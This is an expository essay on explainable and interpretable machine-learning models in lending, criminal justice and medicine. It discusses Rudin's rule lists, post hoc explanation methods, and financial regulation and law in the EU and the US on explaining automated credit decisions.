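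Calling explanations "useless" goes slightly too far, since they can suggest what to test. But the examiner can produce them herself, and Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods. They care most that she designs and runs the tests, rather than the supplier. A bigger gap in their solution is that a test for discrimination across thousands of applicants doesn't show why the bank rejected a particular one. That applicant needs somebody independent to run the model on her own record, with any errors in it corrected.

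The table applies the questions about suppliers and checking to four settings.

| Setting | Supplier | Can the recipient check? | Is an approximation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer debugs her own model | The developer | Yes, by rerunning the model | Yes, as a lead to test |
| A doctor uses a diagnostic tool | A company that mostly shares her aim | Partly, against the scan and the patient | Sometimes, if trials show that it improves diagnosis |
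| A supervisor examines a bank's model | The bank | Yes, with access to the model | Not alone, because she can test the model directly |
| An applicant contests a refusal | The lender | Usually not | Not unless someone independent has checked it |

The people giving and receiving an explanation can start with shared interests and later have conflicting ones. A hospital and its patient both want a correct diagnosis, but if the patient sues over a missed tumour, the hospital gains from an explanation that makes the error look reasonable.

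### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would avoid these problems in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models from the start. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
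4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin describes the model as involving only age and past crimes, although the published version also uses sex in its first rule. (She lists sex as optional.)

The rules look like something a person wrote from experience, but an algorithm called CORELS found them. It looks for the list that minimises

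share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to test them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them without testing. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

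A defendant's lawyer can work out from the list exactly what would change the prediction. For example, the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences because of his age and sex, and his lawyer can argue that this is unfair. A judge who reads the four lines can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so would know to consider it separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

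A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 answers with a 1% chance of error, a defendant's record has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. With three answers, the chance is about 3%. Most errors won't change the prediction, but a defendant can check three entries more easily than 130.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that a secret score had no advantage over a public one. It doesn't show that four lines can match the best complex model, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The rule list also makes about as many mistakes as COMPAS, but people can dispute them because the rules are public.

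### Where interpretable models keep up

Rudin claims more broadly that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of arrests. She reports that this was true for predicting reoffending, under many definitions of it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. Readable results helped her team find faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, and the most accurate models in the end were simple.

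Bordt and colleagues' supplementary material gives the accuracy of both kinds of model on two datasets, although they weren't trying to settle this question. On the German credit data, a logistic regression was right about 74% of the time and boosted trees about 76%. On the diabetes data, a linear regression reached 71% and a random forest 74%. The complex models were slightly better, but the datasets contain only 1,000 and 442 records. If Bordt and colleagues held out a fifth of each for testing, the differences amount to about four applicants and three patients and could be due to chance.

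Complex models have a clearer advantage with images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. The interpretable language model Steerling-8B performed worse than comparable models, though its design may not be the only reason.

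Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. Her experience covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, but she is only one researcher, and she was writing before most current uses of language models. A simple way for an institution to check whether it needs a black box is to train both a black-box model and an interpretable one on its own data and compare them.

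If the complex model is only slightly more accurate, the institution should also count the mistakes that people can correct afterwards. Suppose a complex model decides 7,600 of 10,000 applications correctly and a simple one decides 7,400 correctly, and 600 of each model's wrong decisions result from errors in the applicants' records. If half of these applicants find the error when they can read the model, but only a tenth do with an approximate explanation, corrections add 300 right decisions to the simple model's total and 60 to the complex model's. The simple model then has more right decisions, 7,700 to 7,660. With 300 such errors instead of 600, the complex model still has more, 7,630 to 7,550. These numbers are invented, but a lender could estimate its own from appeals.

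Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Companies that charge for each prediction would also lose income if anyone could apply the rules for free. She considers this loss of income the hardest obstacle and sees no solution except policy.

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it would produce the missing accuracy comparison without requiring anyone to assume the result.

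An interpretable model doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the lender still chooses the data and the features. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that has tested them in adversarial settings.

### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on those reasons. Critics also object that post hoc explanations can be biased or make users overconfident. Human explanations can too, and Hatherley and colleagues ask why machines should be held to a higher standard.

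Their main evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone, and were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

Other trials have been less favourable. In the American experiment on acute respiratory failure, for example, heatmaps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model. Hatherley and colleagues accept that researchers need to find out when explanations help. A hospital considering a tool should therefore ask for a trial of that tool that includes cases where its predictions are wrong.

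The comparison with human experts is persuasive up to a point. A patient can ask a doctor follow-up questions, and a doctor whose reasons keep turning out to be wrong can lose her reputation or licence, but neither check applies to a heatmap. The comparison works best when a doctor uses the explanation as one piece of evidence and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest several precautions. The software could make doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's, or wait 30 seconds for its recommendation. It could show several explanations instead of one. The hospital could tell doctors how the company designed and tested the system, where it is unreliable and what data it learned from. A doctor could use this information to justify relying on a prediction even if the heatmap were wrong.

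*Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, is more sceptical. It accepts that post hoc methods have shown some potential but concludes that they can't resolve the debate over black boxes. It argues that the methods' aims are often unclear, especially since different people need different explanations, and that the focus on explaining outputs has led researchers to neglect whether anyone is justified in accepting them. Hatherley and colleagues concede part of this, claiming only that an explanation can contribute to a justification. They also say post hoc explanations are no "silver bullet".

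This defence mostly concerns doctors who share an aim with the people who built the tool, so it doesn't contradict Bordt and colleagues. It gives little support to a lender who sends a rejected applicant a list of attributions.

### What financial regulators might allow

Bank supervisors usually have more power than applicants to demand information, but they also want banks to manage risk well, and a complex model may help with that. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider how regulators could balance the need for information against the benefits of complex models. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published the paper in September 2025, but the paper presents its authors' views, not official policy.

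The paper lists five limitations of current explanation techniques:

- An explanation may not faithfully represent the model's decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

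Existing rules on models are mostly general and often don't mention explainability, but banks still have to document how a model works, have independent staff validate it, and make sure that senior managers understand it well enough to challenge it. These requirements are hard to meet with complex models, and harder when the model comes from an outside supplier. In a British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used because third parties had supplied the models. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

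Despite the five limitations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that don't fully meet the standard for explanations. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. As a first step, regulators could make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler challengers under varied conditions. This requirement is close to Rudin's weaker proposal, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues start from the view that complexity often improves performance. In a footnote, they mention a Canadian report that expresses doubt about this.

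The bank would also have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model's outputs stay consistent, better control of the data, human oversight and automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. If a model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, regulators could require the bank to be ready to stop using it quickly.

The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Regulators might allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk or set a stricter output floor. If the standard method requires $100 million of capital and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least $80 million, even if its own model calculates $60 million.

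Most of these safeguards limit the damage from a bad model without improving the explanation. An output floor works even if nobody understands the model, but human oversight may not, because a person who can't tell when the model is wrong may approve its mistakes. The safeguards also protect the bank more than its customers. An output floor doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected. She has to rely on other laws because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, existing guidelines don't explicitly cover firms' responsibility to the people affected.

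### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that nobody had authoritatively settled whether this right included an explanation, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide.

In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a mobile phone company's refusal to give a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step would not meet this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The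 court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must be faithful, so relying on a surrogate that merely matches the outputs is risky for compliance. The court's suggestion about different data is easier to follow, since the company can change the customer's data and run its own model. Letting an authority examine the secret material also partly answers Bordt and colleagues' objection, because someone other than the supplier can then check the explanation.

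Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer (the organisation using the system) bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the data protection rules on solely automated decisions, it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 86 sets no minimum fidelity for explanations, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

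The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 would apply, but the position is now less clear. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those on the list (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so its own date may not have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Anyone who wants to use the right before December 2027 should check the amended text.

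### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

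For the product score, a lender could therefore list only "amount owed" and "late payments". Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn how much debt to repay. The rule is stricter about which factors the lender names. A notice based on a surrogate like Lakkaraju and Bastani's would break the rule despite perfect fidelity. A lender should therefore confirm that the model uses each factor named in the notice, for example by changing the factor and rerunning the model.

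The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) applied these requirements to complex algorithms. According to the circular, a lender can't excuse a failure to give accurate reasons by arguing that its technology is too complicated to understand. According to a footnote in the Federal Register version (2022), post hoc explanations are approximations, and lenders must still be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

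The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on its sample forms for rejection notices (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The notice of withdrawal in the Federal Register (2025) covers more than 50 documents and contains no specific criticism of the footnote. The bureau said that it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that people's reliance on guidance was not a sufficient reason to keep it. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

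Guidance of this kind is generally non-binding, so its withdrawal leaves the Act and Regulation B unchanged. A lender still has to name the factors it actually considered, and it can hardly know whether it has done so without checking the explanation against the model. However, the bureau no longer explicitly states the need for validation and is less inclined to take enforcement action. In its notice, the bureau points out that other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers, so a lender that stops checking its explanations may still have to defend them.
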